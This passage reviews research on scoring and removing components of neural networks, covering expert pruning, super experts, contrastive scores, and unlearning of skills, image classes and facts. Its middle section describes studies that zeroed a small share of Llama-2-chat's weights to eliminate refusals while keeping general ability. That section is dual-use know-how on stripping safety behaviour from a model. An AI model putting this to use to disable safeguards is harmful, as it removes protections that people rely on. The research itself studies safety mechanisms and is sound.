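If the aim is to save memory, storing each weight in fewer bits may do less damage than pruning. With four-bit weights, Qwen3-30B-A3B shrank to a quarter of its original size, and its score on one coding test fell from 81.4% to 80.5%. Removing half the experts instead saved less memory and lowered the score to 78.0%. Pruning becomes worthwhile when four-bit weights still take too much memory. At an eighth of the original size, the model scored 77.6% with four-bit weights and half its experts, but 28.6% with two-bit weights and all its experts.

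### Fine-tuning as a way of measuring

Fine-tuning follows gradients, so one can also rank experts by how much a short fine-tuning run changes how the router treats them. Chowdhury and colleagues proved, for a simplified mixture-of-experts model, that removing the experts whose router weights grow least during full fine-tuning preserves accuracy. Fully fine-tuning a 47-billion-parameter model just to decide which experts to remove makes little sense, so Janati, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) then tried much smaller fine-tuning runs in *Router Sensitivity Under Lightweight Fine-Tuning Identifies Prunable Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Models*.

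Their main score compares the length of an expert's row of router weights before and after fine-tuning:

score = | ‖w after‖ − ‖w before‖ |

The change in length of a router row w is related to the gradient-based scores for single weights. A small change Δw alters the length by about w·Δw/‖w‖. After one plain gradient step, Δw is proportional to the gradient g, so the score is proportional to |w·g|/‖w‖, where w·g is the sum of weight times gradient over the row. The actual runs take hundreds of steps with an optimiser that rescales each one, so the two kinds of score are only loosely related. The change in length also misses changes of direction. If a row turns from (3, 4) to (4, 3), its length stays at 5 and its score is zero, although the router now treats many tokens differently.

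Some fine-tuning methods change the activations that reach the router but not the router's weights. For these methods, Janati and colleagues run the original and fine-tuned models on the same held-out tokens and score each expert by the root mean square difference in its logit. This second score does detect a change of direction.

They tested Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct. For the main experiment, they fine-tuned only the router for 500 steps on general instructions, using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights frozen. The rank, which controls the size of these matrices, was 8, and LoRA trained 0.002% as many parameters as the model has. They then discarded the added matrices and removed the lowest-scoring experts from the original model. For comparison, they also ranked experts by weight size and at random. The table gives accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult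 exam questions with ten answer options, on which the unpruned model scored 44.8%.

| Experts removed per layer (of 8) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight size | 43.9% | 27.5% | 22.3% | 15.9% |
| Random | 41.9% | 34.7% | 29.3% | 16.3% |
| Router sensitivity, rank 2 | 38.9% | 33.2% | 27.7% | 23.4% |
| Router sensitivity, rank 8 | 40.2% | 35.8% | 31.4% | 27.5% |
| Router sensitivity, rank 16 | 40.6% | 36.3% | 32.2% | 28.8% |

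Router sensitivity is far ahead when half the experts are removed, but both baselines beat it when only one is removed. In between, the results are less clear than the averages suggest. Repeated runs of the same setting differed by up to 2.2 points, and the rank-8 version's lead over random choice stays within that margin until the fourth expert is removed. The rank-2 version does worse than random choice for the first three removals. Random choice was also tested only once at each level, so luck may explain part of the sudden drop from 29.3% to 16.3%.

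Training more of the model made the ranking worse. With four experts removed, accuracy was 27.5% when LoRA changed only the router and 24.4% when it also changed the attention blocks and the experts. Janati and colleagues suggest that training can then lower the loss by changing what the experts compute, so the router's weights reflect less of what the task needs.

The logit score worked about as well as the weight score with IA3, a fine-tuning method that only learns multipliers for activations. It gave 28.0% with IA3 and four experts removed, and 25.4% with Houlsby adapters, which insert small extra networks. These two runs used a different training budget from the LoRA runs, so they can be fairly compared only with each other.

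Router sensitivity had its clearest success on a second model, a version of Qwen1.5-MoE with 20 experts per layer. Janati and colleagues fully fine-tuned this model on mathematics and tested it on eleven mathematics benchmarks, so the fine-tuning data matched the test. The model averaged 61.5% before pruning. With five experts removed from each layer, it averaged 58.1% under router sensitivity and 37.6% under random choice. With ten removed, it averaged 49.7% under router sensitivity, 39.1% under weight size and 4.4% under random choice.

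Weight size and random choice are weak baselines, and no test has compared router sensitivity with REAP on the same data and software. Janati and colleagues compare their Mixtral results with published ones by dividing each pruned model's score by its score before pruning. With half the experts removed, router sensitivity kept 86% of the original accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, and REAP kept 84%. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, router sensitivity kept 74% and REAP kept 95%. AIMER, which uses only the experts' stored weights and needs no calibration data, kept 87% on ARC-Challenge and 98% on BoolQ.

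Jaiswal and colleagues (2025) tested gradients more directly by comparing 16 scores for removing experts from Mixtral, including gradient-based ones. Janati and colleagues and Lasby and colleagues both report that the summed output norm did best. So far, the evidence doesn't justify the extra computation of a backward pass or a fine-tuning run for general-purpose expert pruning, except perhaps when someone is fine-tuning the model anyway.

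### Super experts

Selection frequency can overstate or understate an expert's importance. It overstates importance if the router often selects an expert whose output is close to zero, a possibility that Herbst and colleagues raise. Understating importance is far more dangerous. Su and colleagues found that the entire model depends on a few experts, which they call super experts, because of their effect on a few tokens.

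Qwen3-30B-A3B has three of them, one in each of three early layers. The largest values in their outputs are 744, 540 and 430, while no other expert exceeds 64. The damage spreads through the model as follows:

1. On the first token of a text, the router gives the super experts exceptionally high scores.
2. Their extreme outputs add to the first token's numbers, and stay there through nearly all the later layers.
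3. In the attention blocks, these extreme values cause later tokens to direct most of their attention to the first token, whatever it means. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.
4. Without the super experts, the first token loses about 90% of the attention it used to receive. That attention goes to other tokens instead, and the model's computation goes wrong from there on.

Su and colleagues skipped these experts whenever the router selected them, and compared the result with skipping the same number of random experts, averaged over five runs. When the model answered directly, skipping these experts cut its accuracy on grade-school arithmetic problems from 89.6% to 42.4%, while skipping random experts left it at 89.8%. When the model could reason at length before answering, skipping these experts cut its score on a harder mathematics test from 88% to 1.4%, and it repeated itself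 until it reached the length limit. Drawing the random experts from the same layers gave similar results to drawing them from any layer, so the choice of layers does not explain the damage.

Other models have super experts too. Mixtral-8x7B has one among its 256 experts, and removing it cut average accuracy from 68% to 49%. DeepSeek-R1 has ten among more than 15,000. Removing them cut its average score on reasoning and coding tests from 75.6% to 1.8%. Perplexity rose only from 3.3 to 5.2, so anyone who checked only perplexity would have badly underestimated the damage.

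Token counts don't identify super experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B selects 8 of 128 experts for each token, so in a text of 2,048 tokens the average expert runs 128 times. Processing the first token adds only one to an expert's count, even when its output there is decisive. A score based on output size does register that extreme value, but averaging dilutes it with the expert's ordinary outputs on other tokens. Su and colleagues avoid this dilution by using each expert's maximum output. They classify an expert as a super expert if its largest output is in the top 0.5% and more than a tenth of the largest in the model, and if it is in a layer where the extreme values build up.

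Large outputs in the last layers don't make an expert a super expert, because they play no part in creating attention sinks. The same experts qualified on web text, Chinese exam questions, arithmetic and code, and further training of the base model didn't change which ones qualified. One can therefore find them once and exempt them from pruning, whatever score one uses for the other experts.

### Abilities missing from the calibration data

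For most experts, whether they look dispensable depends on the calibration data. Lasby and colleagues removed a quarter of Qwen3-30B-A3B's experts in two separate runs, computing the scores from code in one and from general web text in the other. Before pruning, the model scored 55.8% on coding and 72.1% on multiple-choice questions.

| Score | Code data: coding | Code data: multiple choice | Web data: coding | Web data: multiple choice |
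|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 55.3% | 60.0% | 0% | 70.9% |
| Summed norm | 55.4% | 60.3% | 0% | 71.3% |
| REAP | 55.1% | 66.5% | 50.8% | 70.2% |

When the scores were computed on web text, pruning with two of the three left models that answered multiple-choice questions almost as well as before but solved no coding problems. Multiple-choice tests alone would not have revealed this failure, and the summed norm even scored higher than REAP on them.

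REAP probably did better here because it is an average, so an expert that mostly handles code doesn't score lower for running rarely on web text. This doesn't always protect coding ability. When Lasby and colleagues repeated the test on ERNIE-4.5-21B, coding accuracy fell from 52% to about 13% under all three scores. Even on Qwen3-30B-A3B, coding accuracy was only 22% when REAP was used to remove half the experts instead of a quarter. Mixtral lost much less. With a quarter of its experts removed using REAP, it scored 23% on coding after calibration on web text and 26% after calibration on code. Presumably, with only eight experts per layer, none of them specialises in code.

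Scores from fine-tuning have the same weakness. Janati and colleagues fine-tuned Mixtral on general instructions and then pruned it. Its accuracy on grade-school arithmetic stayed at about 52% with one expert removed per layer, then fell to 40%, 27% and 12% as they removed more. Accuracy on science questions, which need less step-by-step calculation, fell only from 54% to 47% over the same range. They recommend fine-tuning on the abilities the pruned model has to keep. They also cite Bai and colleagues, who found that with half the experts removed, switching the calibration data from general text to mathematics raised arithmetic accuracy by at least nine points.

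An ability that doesn't appear in the data used for pruning can still survive if it depends on parts of the model that pruning doesn't change. Lasby and colleagues removed 30% of the experts of Kimi-Linear-48B using texts of at most 16,384 tokens, then tested the pruned model on prompts of up to 131,072 tokens. Its score rose from 36.8% to 37.2% on one long-text benchmark and fell from 55.7% to 52.3% on another. Finding information in a long text probably depends heavily on the attention layers, which expert pruning doesn't change.

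## How can a score separate one behaviour from everything else the model does?

The components that rank highest for one behaviour are often ones the whole model depends on. Wei and colleagues use the example of a user asking for five steps to commit fraud. To refuse, a model has to understand that the user wants a list of steps, recognise that fraud is illegal, and write a grammatical reply. Components that do any of this work score highly on refusals, although only recognising the crime is specific to safety. Contrastive scores are meant to separate behaviour-specific components from general ones by comparing each component's score on target data with its score on general data.

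### Difference, ratio and set difference

There are several ways to combine the two scores, and they can disagree completely. Take three invented components:

| Component | Target score | General score | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 1 | 1.1 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 20 |

A ranks highest on the raw target score, but it matters almost as much for everything else. Subtracting the general score from the target score puts B first, and dividing by the general score puts C first. A set difference takes the components that rank highest on the target data and drops any that also rank near the top on the general data. Here, A and B are the top two on the target data and A is the top one on the general data, so only B remains.

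If the scores estimate the effect of removing a component, the difference is the target effect minus the side damage, with the two weighted equally. *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2026) also defines a version that multiplies the target score by a number w before subtracting. As w grows, the ranking approaches that of the raw target score. In the example, w only has to exceed about 1.14 for A to overtake B.

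The ratio is the target effect per unit of damage, so it suits someone with a fixed limit on total damage. C is a reasonable choice under such a limit because, if effects are additive, fifteen components like C have the same target effect as B, with a total damage of 0.15 instead of 1.

But ratios favour nearly inactive components, whose scores are hard to measure. If C's true general score is 0.05 rather than 0.01, its ratio falls from 20 to 4. The same error lowers B's ratio only from 3 to 2.9. A component that is inactive on all the general data has an infinite ratio, even if it is barely active on the target data. Among thousands of nearly inactive neurons, some will have high ratios by chance and rank at the top, especially if the calibration set is small.

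Pochinkov and Schoots therefore add a small constant ε to the denominator:

score = target / (general + ε)

With ε = 0.1, the scores of A, B and C are 1.1, 2.7 and 1.8, so B comes first. The constant ε has to suit the scale of the scores. C still comes first if ε is below about 0.06, and A does if it is above about 2.4, because a very large constant makes the general score irrelevant.

*Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models via Long–Short Contrastive Pruning* (2026) compares neurons' activity on long and short solutions to the same kind of problem. It sets the constant in the ratio separately for each layer, at 1% of the median neuron's mean squared activation. The ratio was still noisy and close to one for most neurons, so the paper uses a set difference instead. It protects the 30% of neurons in each layer that an ordinary pruning score ranks highest,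 along with two other groups, and removes unprotected neurons that are clearly more active on long solutions.

*Unlearning Noise in PINNs* (2026), a paper on networks that solve physics equations, also discounts chance differences, but in another way. It measures the shift in a neuron's mean activation between the two datasets relative to how much the activation normally varies. A shift of 1 then counts for more in a neuron that normally varies by 0.5 than in one that varies by 10. But this score ignores the overall size of the activations, so a neuron that barely activates can still rank high.

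A set difference uses only ranks, which helps when the two datasets produce scores on different scales. If every general score in the example were five times as large, subtracting the scores would pick C, but the set difference would still pick B. However, the protected group has a sharp cutoff, so a component just inside it is kept however much it contributes to the target behaviour, while one just outside can be removed. *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening* (2023) shrinks each selected weight according to its relative importance for the target data, whereas weights selected by a set difference are normally set to zero.

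All these rules work with gradient-based and activation-based scores alike, and with an expert's selection counts on two kinds of prompts.

### The demonstration on Llama-2-chat

Wei and colleagues gave the first clear demonstration that contrasting target data with general data matters, using Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-2-13B-chat. For target data, they used harmful requests paired with the model's refusals, and for general data, ordinary instructions and answers with anything related to safety removed. They then zeroed the selected weights and measured refusals on 100 other harmful requests and general ability on six standard tests.

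Removing the weights with the highest refusal scores, whether from SNIP or Wanda, eliminated refusals in the 7-billion-parameter model but also cut average accuracy on six tests from 0.58 to about 0.35. Guessing would score about 0.38, since three of the tests have two answer options and the others normally have four, so the model had lost essentially all the ability the tests measure.

Removing under 3% of the weights, chosen by set difference, eliminated most refusals while accuracy stayed above 0.5. This is far better, but at an accuracy of 0.51 to 0.53, the model has still lost about a quarter to a third of its original lead over guessing. When Wei and colleagues removed under 1% of the weights, accuracy was 0.54 to 0.58. The model still refused most harmful requests in ordinary use, but not under adversarial prompting.

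They also trained a simple classifier on each attention head's output to tell harmful from harmless requests, and used its accuracy to choose which heads to remove. For about half of the 1,024 heads, the classifier was more than 95% accurate. Yet removing the heads with the most accurate classifiers gave a worse trade-off than the set difference did, because many heads carry information about harmfulness, including some that do little to produce a refusal. The comparison is imperfect, since removing a whole head is much cruder than removing single weights.

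Wei and colleagues ran the set difference only with SNIP, because SNIP had done slightly better than Wanda in early trials. Both scores failed without contrast, so the results are much stronger evidence for using contrast than for using gradients. Karamat and Chamon (2026), in *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?*, later combined a set difference with an activation-based score on the same model. This again removed many refusals, while general accuracy stayed close to its original level. Neither paper reports results for both scores under the same contrastive rule.

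The comparison also favoured the set difference because Wei and colleagues searched many combinations of its two cut-offs, whereas each plain ranking had only one cut-off. That search may explain some of the advantage, but it is unlikely to explain a gap between an accuracy above 0.5 and one at the level of guessing.

### How much the two rankings overlap

The set difference can work only if the two rankings differ enough near the top. To measure this, Wei and colleagues used SNIP to rank the weights and compared the top 5% for refusals with the top 5% for general instructions. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of components two sets share divided by the number in at least one of them. It is 0 for sets with nothing in common and 1 for identical sets.

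The refusal set and the general set each held 5% of the weights. Subtracting the general set from the refusal set left about 2.4% of the weights, so roughly half of the top weights for refusals were also top weights for everything else. Two random sets of this size would share only 5% of their members.

Overlap was lower in feed-forward blocks than in attention blocks, which suggests that feed-forward blocks separate behaviours more. Pochinkov and Schoots found something similar when they used the ratio rule to remove coding ability. They recorded the largest gap between the drop in accuracy on code and the drop on general text. In OPT-1.3B, this gap was 59.6 points when they removed feed-forward neurons and 28.4 when they removed attention neurons. Removing feed-forward neurons also produced a larger gap in two other models, but in Pythia-1.4B the gaps were nearly equal, at 46.2 and 46.6.

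Sets of whole neurons overlap too. *NeuronTune* (2025) found 64 to 104 neurons shared between the safety and general sets in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, depending on the cut-offs. With 2,000 neurons in each set, the size the paper plots, that would be 3% to 5% of each set. The number of shared neurons rose as the sets grew, which would happen to some extent even if the neurons were chosen at random.

### Newer models and other behaviours

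In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) applied the set difference to Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with the opposite aim. They looked for weights that help a model write harmful answers and removed them.

They changed the score to suit this aim. For the target data, they kept the sign of weight times gradient to select weights whose removal should make the harmful answer less likely. Removing weights with the opposite sign made the models more harmful. For the general data, they used absolute values, because a weight with a large influence in either direction is worth protecting.

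Removing about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights (40,000 to 80,000 in a model with eight billion) was enough to reduce harmfulness. When a test supplied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the opening words of a harmful answer, harmfulness fell by 92%, with a loss of at most five points on trivia questions. The reduction was still 82% after the researchers also disabled the model's refusals, so it didn't come only from refusing more often.

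Orgad and colleagues also ran controls that the Llama-2 study lacked. Removing random weights, matched in number and size within each weight matrix, changed neither harmfulness nor general ability. Removing the next-ranked weights reduced harmfulness less than removing the top-ranked ones. The ranking therefore distinguishes weights by their effect on harmfulness, even near the top.

Contrast couldn't isolate every behaviour, however. Targeting the weights behind correct trivia answers reduced the models' ability to write harmful answers roughly in step with their factual accuracy. The same method had separated harmful answers from trivia, so the failure probably reflects how the models store facts. A contrastive score can only find a separation that already exists in the network.

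Training seems to affect whether harmful behaviour can be separated from general ability. Orgad and colleagues tested public checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B from successive stages of training, after disabling refusals and allowing a loss of up to ten points on trivia. The best reduction in harmfulness was 38.5% after training on example conversations and 94.1% after the next stage, which trains the model to prefer better answers over worse ones. Model size also matters. In the Qwen2.5 family, they could not separate harmful answers from general ability at 1.5 billion parameters, could do so with a substantial loss of general ability at 7 billion, and got the best results at 14 and 32 billion.

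As in pruning, abilities that the data don't cover are at risk. After the removal, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 70% of harmless questions about personal finance, up from 2%. The general data contained no safety-related prompts, so they probably did little to protect weights that help the model answer harmless questions close to forbidden topics. The Qwen models still answered most of these questions, though they often apologised first.

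### Whether different data find the same weights

If a behaviour had its own fixed set of weights, different examples of that behaviour should lead to the same set. Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, using ten sets of harmful requests and refusals on four models. They measured the overlap by dividing the number of weights that appeared in all ten selections by the number that appeared in any.

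| Score | Overlap of the top-ranked weights | Overlap after subtracting general weights |
|---|---|---|
| SNIP | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |

This test is strict because a weight is excluded if it is absent from even one selection. Ten random selections of a few per cent of the weights would share almost none, so these selections clearly have something in common, though they are far from identical.

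Wanda's higher agreement between datasets is weaker evidence in its favour than it seems. One of the two factors in its score is the size of the weight, which doesn't depend on the data, so scores from two datasets will partly agree even if the activations differ.

Overlap falls after the subtraction because much of what the selections share is general ability. The remaining selections depend more on the topic of the requests. When each dataset covered a single kind of harm, datasets with more similar topics gave more similar selections, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.77 for SNIP and Wanda. This is a problem for anyone who wants to protect one fixed set of weights, a strategy that gave little protection against fine-tuning when Wei and colleagues tried it.

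Different selections can still have similar effects. Orgad and colleagues found that removing weights selected using examples of one kind of harm, such as writing malware, greatly reduced harmful answers of other kinds. Li and colleagues present their result as a finding about consistency and don't dispute that the selected weights affect safety.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, found that even directions, meaning patterns of change across many weights, did not separate safety from other behaviour in five Llama and Qwen models. They took the main directions in which safety training had changed each model, then fine-tuned the model further and kept only the part of the new change that lay along those directions. Compared with random directions, these preserved more of the effect of training on both mathematics and harmful answers, whereas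 directions specific to safety should affect harmful fine-tuning more than useful fine-tuning. Removing the directions after training on a mixture reduced both mathematical ability and harmfulness.

This is consistent with the Llama-2 results, because Ponkshe and colleagues chose directions by how much safety training had changed them, without subtracting those that matter for general tasks. Wei and colleagues did subtract these in a second experiment, which removed directions instead of single weights. Most refusals disappeared while accuracy stayed at about 0.58. The directions that safety training changes most seem to resemble component A in the example above, with a large effect on the target behaviour and nearly as large an effect on everything else.

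## Which scores work best for removing a skill, a class or a fact?

Comparing scores on target data and general data still requires choosing which score to use. Much of the evidence for this choice comes from machine unlearning, which tries to make a trained model behave as if it had never learned something, such as a broad skill like writing code, a class of images or a single fact. A score that works for one of these may fail for another.

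### Skills

Pochinkov and Schoots removed coding ability from language models while trying to preserve their performance on other text. They ranked neurons by the ratio of their activity on code to their activity on general text, zeroed the top 2%, recomputed every score on the pruned model, and repeated this for 50 steps. Recomputing worked slightly better than removing the same number of neurons at once. When one part of a network is removed, another sometimes takes over its function, and scores computed on the original model can't measure that.

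They ran this procedure with frequency, mean absolute value, root mean square and standard deviation on four models with 355 million to 1.4 billion parameters. For each statistic, they recorded the largest gap between the drop in accuracy on code and the drop on general text. The choice of statistic hardly mattered for the feed-forward neurons of OPT-1.3B but made a substantial difference in Galactica-1.3B. They used the mean absolute value for their main experiments because it performed well most consistently across models and types of block.

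OPT is the only one of the four models that sets negative activations to zero. This limits how much the statistics can differ and may explain part of the contrast with Galactica. No gradient-based score was tested on these models, so the ranking covers only activation-based scores.

In OPT-6.7B, the largest OPT model they pruned, reducing accuracy on code by about 35% also reduced accuracy on general text by 5%. Reducing code accuracy by about 80% reduced general accuracy by 20%. Code accuracy therefore fell about seven points for each of the first five points lost on general text, but only about three for each further point. When perplexity on code rose 64-fold, perplexity on general text doubled. Average loss therefore rose by about 4.2 on code and 0.7 on general text.

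How cleanly a skill can be removed depends on what one wants to keep. Pochinkov and Schoots found it harder to separate Python from other programming languages than to separate code from general text. Removing toxic writing was easier. In GPT-2 Large, pruning reduced the share of toxic comments from 3.5% to 0.3%, while perplexity rose from 18.0 to 18.5.

For models that handle both images and text, Liu and colleagues add up versions of all four statistics. They tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, which had learned the profiles of 500 invented people, and selected neurons in order to remove 10% of those profiles. The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions about three groups.

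| Neurons removed | People to forget | People to remember | Real celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 46.7% | 51.8% |
| 2% | 38.4% | 44.9% | 48.0% |
| 5% | 37.8% | 41.6% | 45.0% |
| 10% | 34.8% | 34.2% | 43.1% |

Removing the top 2% of neurons lowered the model's score by 10.8 points on the people to forget and 1.8 points on the people to remember. Going from 2% to 10% lowered it by another 3.6 points on the first group and 10.7 on the second. At 10%, the model scored no better on the people to remember than on the people to forget, so nearly all the selective forgetting came from removing the first 2%.

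Pruning at 2% beat gradient ascent, which trains the model to raise its loss on the data to forget. Gradient ascent left accuracy at 43.9% on the people to forget and 41.9% on the people to remember. But the main experiments compare the combined score with training methods such as gradient ascent, not with each statistic alone, so they don't show whether combining four statistics works better than using one.

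### Classes

Removing a class from an image classifier allows a cleaner test, because researchers can retrain the network without that class and see how closely the edited network matches the retrained one.

Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), by Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup, is the best-known gradient-based method for this. It works in three steps:

1. Compute each weight's importance as its diagonal Fisher information, once over the full training set and once over the images to forget.
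2. Select every weight whose importance for the images to forget is more than α times its importance for the full set.
3. Multiply each selected weight by λ times the ratio of full-set importance to forget-set importance, unless that would enlarge it.

Suppose α is 10 and λ is 1. A weight with an importance of 50 for the images to forget and 2 for the full set has a ratio of 25, so SSD multiplies it by 0.04. If the ratio were 8, SSD would leave the weight unchanged. A later variant, LFSSD, replaces the loss with the squared size of the network's output, so it needs gradients but no labels.

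*UnAct* (Muizz, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026) uses activations instead. It scores the 512 channels in the last block of ResNet-18, an image network, by their average activation on the images to forget. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, it takes the top 1% (six channels) and multiplies their incoming and outgoing weights by 0.01. It then rescores the edited network and repeats the procedure for 20 rounds. Weakened channels drop in the ranking, so later rounds mostly reach new ones.

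The score doesn't compare a channel's activation on the class to forget with its activation on other classes, so a channel that responds to every class would rank high. This matters less in the last block, where channels tend to be specific to a class. On CIFAR-10, the top quarter of channels carried 84% of the total activation on the class to forget and 19% of the activation on the other classes. On CIFAR-100, where a hundred classes share the same 512 channels, the figures were 64% and 25%.

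Muizz and colleagues measure an edited network's distance to retraining by adding its difference in accuracy from the retrained network on the retained classes to the difference on the forgotten class. A distance of zero means the two networks have the same accuracy on both. CIFAR-20 uses the images of CIFAR-100 grouped into 20 broader classes.

| Data and images to forget | SSD | LFSSD | UnAct |
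|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, whole class | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| CIFAR-10, five images | 89.85 | 67.07 | 0.21 |
| CIFAR-20, whole class | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-20, five images | 72.95 | 7.55 | 0.77 |
| CIFAR-100, whole class | 0.50 | 0.38 | 1.15 |
| CIFAR-100, five images | 46.14 | 0.44 | 1.37 |

When a whole class is available, all three methods come within about a point of retraining. Pochinkov and Schoots had found a similar balance when they removed the classes "rocket" and "mushroom" from another image model. Their activation-based pruning kept accuracy on the other classes 0.5 and 0.9 points higher than SSD did, but it left 3% accuracy on mushrooms, compared with 0% for SSD.

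With five images, SSD collapses and UnAct barely changes. It would be easy to conclude that activations need less data than gradients, but LFSSD also uses gradients, and on CIFAR-100 with five images it came closer to retraining than UnAct did. (It had the advantage of gradients computed in advance over the full training set, as SSD did.)

Muizz and colleagues attribute UnAct's stability to its selection rule. UnAct selects a fixed fraction of channels by rank, so it edits the same number of channels with five images as with 5,000. SSD selects every weight above a threshold ratio, so the size of its edit depends on an importance estimate that can come from very few images. The best threshold ratio, α, also varied between datasets, from 8 on CIFAR-10 to 15 on CIFAR-20 and 50 on CIFAR-100. One set of UnAct settings stayed within 3.5 points of retraining on all three datasets, whereas SSD settings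 chosen on two datasets could miss by more than 30 points on the third.

They did not test SSD with selection by rank, so it is unclear exactly how much of the gap the rule explains. A badly chosen threshold is at most part of the problem. When they used the retrained network to pick the best α in the published range for each of five CIFAR-10 images, SSD's distance fell only from 89.9 to 87.5.

Part of the trouble is probably that Fisher information gives the most weight to badly predicted examples, and a sample of five images includes one only by chance. Without one, few weights may pass the threshold and the network may still recognize the class, while a single one may cause far too many weights to pass. With few images, SSD did badly damage the network when removing some classes and left other classes almost intact. LFSSD doesn't depend on prediction errors in this way, which fits its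 better results, but it also badly damaged the network for some classes.

#### When plain activation fails

Selection by rank limits the damage from an edit but doesn't ensure that the edit works. On ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, Muizz and colleagues first ranked feed-forward neurons by the positive part of their activation. The edited model's distance from the retrained model was 95.4, hardly better than the unedited model's 98.1, because the edit hadn't removed the class.

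In ResNet-18, the classifier reads the scored channels directly, so a strongly active channel has a direct effect on the result. A neuron in a transformer reaches the classifier only through its outgoing weights, and a large activation may have no effect on the class in question. They therefore replaced the activation with the neuron's contribution to the class logit, averaged over the images to forget:

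score = a · (w·u) / σ

Here a is the neuron's activation, w its outgoing weights, u the direction that raises the class's logit, and σ the scale used in the final normalisation. If σ = 1, a neuron with activation 5 and w·u = 0 scores 0, while a neuron with activation 1 and w·u = 2 scores 2.

This reduced the distance to 11.5, compared with 33.7 for SSD. SSD did better on two of the five classes, but removing another cut its accuracy on the retained classes to 9.6%. UnAct also lost accuracy on the retained classes, where it averaged 91.9%, 6.5 points below retraining.

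If we ignore the layers in between, the factor w·u/σ is the derivative of the class logit with respect to the activation, so the score that worked is an activation times a simplified gradient. UnAct computes this score without a backward pass, but its results on transformers are no longer evidence that activations alone are enough.

#### Whether the class is really gone

A distance near zero shows only that the network no longer predicts the class. Muizz and colleagues got distances of 0.09, 0.25 and 0.33 on the three datasets by disabling only the class's output, which leaves everything the network learned about the class in place.

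The edited ResNet-18 networks were also trained for ten steps, each using five images of the forgotten class along with images of other classes. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the forgotten class rose back to 68% after SSD and 37% after UnAct. On CIFAR-100, it rose to 40% after SSD and 84% after UnAct. A network retrained without the class reached at most about 1%. Neither kind of score consistently removed the class more thoroughly, and both left enough behind for it to return quickly.

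### Facts

For single facts, researchers have mostly used integrated gradients. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai and colleagues (2022) gave a language model sentences with the answer blanked out and scored each feed-forward neuron by the integrated gradients of the answer's probability. A neuron can score highly on one sentence because of the wording, so they used several sentences expressing the same fact and kept the neurons that scored highly on many of them. Suppressing these knowledge neurons made the right answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely.

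This shows that the neurons influence the answer, but other facts may depend on them too. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2024) built two benchmarks to test how well such methods locate memorised text. In the first, they write a new passage into a small set of weights and check whether a method finds those weights. This gives the test a known right answer, but an artificial one, since ordinary training might not confine a passage to a few weights. In the second, they switch off the neurons that a method selects and measure how much the model forgets of a passage it memorised during training.

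Methods adapted from pruning did well on both benchmarks. One of them, Hard Concrete, uses gradient descent to learn a switch for every neuron, so it chooses the neurons together instead of scoring them one at a time. But *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) notes in its summary of the benchmarks that even when a method finds neurons that contribute to a passage, removing them often affects the model's memory of other passages.

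#### Locating a fact and changing it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) raises a more basic objection, that causal tracing doesn't show where editing a fact will work best. In its tests, the choice of layer predicted an edit's success far better than the fact's tracing result did.

A good layer for inserting a new answer may not be the one that supplied the old answer, because the layers' outputs add up and a change in one layer can override information from another.

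The result is limited because Hase and colleagues tested causal tracing, which measures the effect of restoring activations, and not gradient-based or activation-based rankings of neurons. They also focused mainly on replacing facts, which requires only one place where the new answer can override the old one. Deleting a fact requires dealing with every place that could still produce the old answer, so knowing where the fact is stored might help more with deletion.

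Agarwal and colleagues tested something close to this in SIMU, their method for unlearning text. They score feed-forward neurons by integrated gradients on the text to forget, then train the model to raise its loss on that text and lower it on the text to keep. This training updates only the attention layers and the selected neurons. The comparison below is between SIMU and the same training without the restriction to selected neurons, and shows the share of answers to questions about invented authors that matched exactly.

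| | Llama-2-7B: to forget | Llama-2-7B: to keep | OLMo-1B: to forget | OLMo-1B: to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 85.3% | 85.8% | 77.5% | 78.8% |
| No neuron selection | 10.3% | 72.3% | 22.8% | 78.0% |
| Selected neurons only | 20.0% | 78.0% | 10.3% | 75.5% |

Selection made Llama-2 forget less and keep more, and made OLMo forget more and keep slightly less. Both results trade forgetting against retention, so neither is a clear improvement. A second benchmark, which includes invented personal details and real documents, gives stronger evidence for selection. Llama-2 answered none of the questions about the text to forget, with or without selection, but its accuracy on the text to keep was 71.5% with selection and 62.1% without it. The corresponding accuracies for OLMo were 85.4% and 85.0%.

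Updating fewer neurons of any kind might preserve more of the model, so these gains don't prove that the score found the right neurons. Updating the same number of randomly chosen neurons would help separate the two explanations. That comparison would be especially useful because the published formula, read literally, favours neurons that work against the answer. If the experiments used the formula as published, the benefit must have come from something other than updating the neurons that store the text.

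SIMU's selection rule has a weakness like SSD's. It keeps every neuron that scores above a fixed fraction of the highest score in the layer, so a single neuron can determine how many others qualify. If the fraction is one half and the scores are 10, 4, 3.9 and 3.8, only the first neuron qualifies. If the highest score were 7 instead, all four would.

### Experts

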